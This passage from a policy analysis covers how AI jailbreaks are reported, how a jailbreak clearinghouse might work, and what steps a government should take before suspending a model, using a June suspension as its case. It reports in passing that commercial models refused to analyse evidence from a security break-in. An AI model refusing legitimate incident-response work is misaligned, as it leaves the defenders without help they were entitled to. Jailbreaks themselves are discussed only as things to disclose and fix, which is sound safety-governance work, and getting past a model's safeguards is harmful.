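- Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could always tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals.
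- Accept reports all year and on all the main dangers.
- Share jailbreak data and defences with one another regularly.

The last of these already has a basis in an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share such information. How much they use the agreement isn't public.

They would like an independent clearinghouse to take over most of the work later. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward with money from the developers, and release statistics on how long each model took to fix.

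This would have solved most of the problems Barton-Cooper ran into. An early version may not need a new institution. In July, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process.

However, the clearinghouse would depend on developers' cooperation. CERT/CC's 2025 note shows that companies may not reply even to a well-known coordinator. Publishing repair times would put some pressure on companies that ignored the clearinghouse, but only a law or a contract could oblige them to act. Its collection of working jailbreaks would also make it an attractive target for thieves. Checking the identity of everyone who submitted a report might deter people who work under a pseudonym, as Pliny does.

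CNAS would give the government the central role. It wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process that collects reports of new jailbreaks, tests the jailbreaks, and shares the results across government. The two agencies would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

A government body could get classified intelligence and quick attention from ministries, which an independent clearinghouse might not. But CNAS would also let that body authorise public disclosure, so it could withhold permission indefinitely, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, whereas Gleave and Barton-Cooper's embargo would expire. The plans could work together if a clearinghouse received the reports and set the publication dates, while government testers checked the most serious reports. A government that wanted to delay publication could then be required to give its reasons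 and ask for a fixed extension.

Parts of such a system already exist in the United States. The executive order of 2 June provides for a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse covers cybersecurity in general, so it is unclear how well it would handle a jailbreak that reveals, say, biological information.

### What should happen before a suspension

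Even with a good reporting system, the government would have to decide what to do about a serious jailbreak. It should normally take five steps before forcing a developer to suspend a model. The times below are rough estimates for an urgent case.

| Step | Time needed | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers reproduce the jailbreak | Hours | Public accounts mention no such test before the order |
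| They try the same tasks on other models | Hours for the reported results, days for harder tasks | Anthropic had compared the reported results by the evening of the order |
| The developer sees the evidence and responds | The same day | Several calls, but only verbal evidence from the government, according to Anthropic |
| The government sets a deadline and a condition for meeting it | One to three days | 90 minutes, according to Anthropic |
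| Users get notice | Hours to a day | The order took effect at once, and access ended that night |

The first three steps are feasible even in an emergency. The UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop new jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so repeating a documented one should usually be quicker. Anthropic compared Amazon's results with those of other models within three days of Fable 5's release, and independent testers could have done the same with access to the models and the report. They would have needed longer to find out whether the technique also worked on flaws that weaker models miss, but they could have started over the weekend.

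Amazon shared its report with US officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. If the EU's reporting timetable had applied, testers would have had 72 hours, until Sunday night, to make an assessment. By then, Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington. A final report would have been due after 14 days, on 25 June, five days before the government lifted the controls.

The hearing need not be formal. Amodei spoke to senior officials several times on 12 June and argued that the bypass was narrow. According to Politico, as cited by Nolan, Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. But a developer needs to see a technical claim in writing to answer it properly, and officials will find the answer hard to judge unless their own tester is on the call.

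A deadline is useful only if the developer can meet its condition. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Officials could instead require that the model block the reported technique and its close variants in an independent test. If a classifier won't be ready by the deadline, the developer could limit agents or send risky requests to a weaker model until it is.

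Notifying users is the hardest step to fit into an emergency, because attackers would also learn that they need to hurry. The developer would have to tighten its safeguards at the same time. Some warning is still worthwhile. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Suddenly losing a model could be especially harmful to a security team responding to an attack. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July, the commercial models it tried refused to analyse the evidence, so its staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as *Policy Pulse* recounts. A team without such a substitute would need time to find one.

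In some emergencies, even a day's delay would be too long. If criminals were using a jailbreak to shut down power stations, the government should be able to restrict the model first and take the other steps while the restrictions were in force. The restrictions could expire after 72 hours unless independent tests supported them. Officials could then act quickly on weak evidence, but would need better evidence to keep a model offline for weeks.

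Two representatives introduced a related bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models. *Policy Pulse* reports that defying a shutdown order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The triggers it lists for such an order include a model that disobeys its operators and threats of mass casualties or damage, so a jailbreak like the one Amazon found would probably not qualify.
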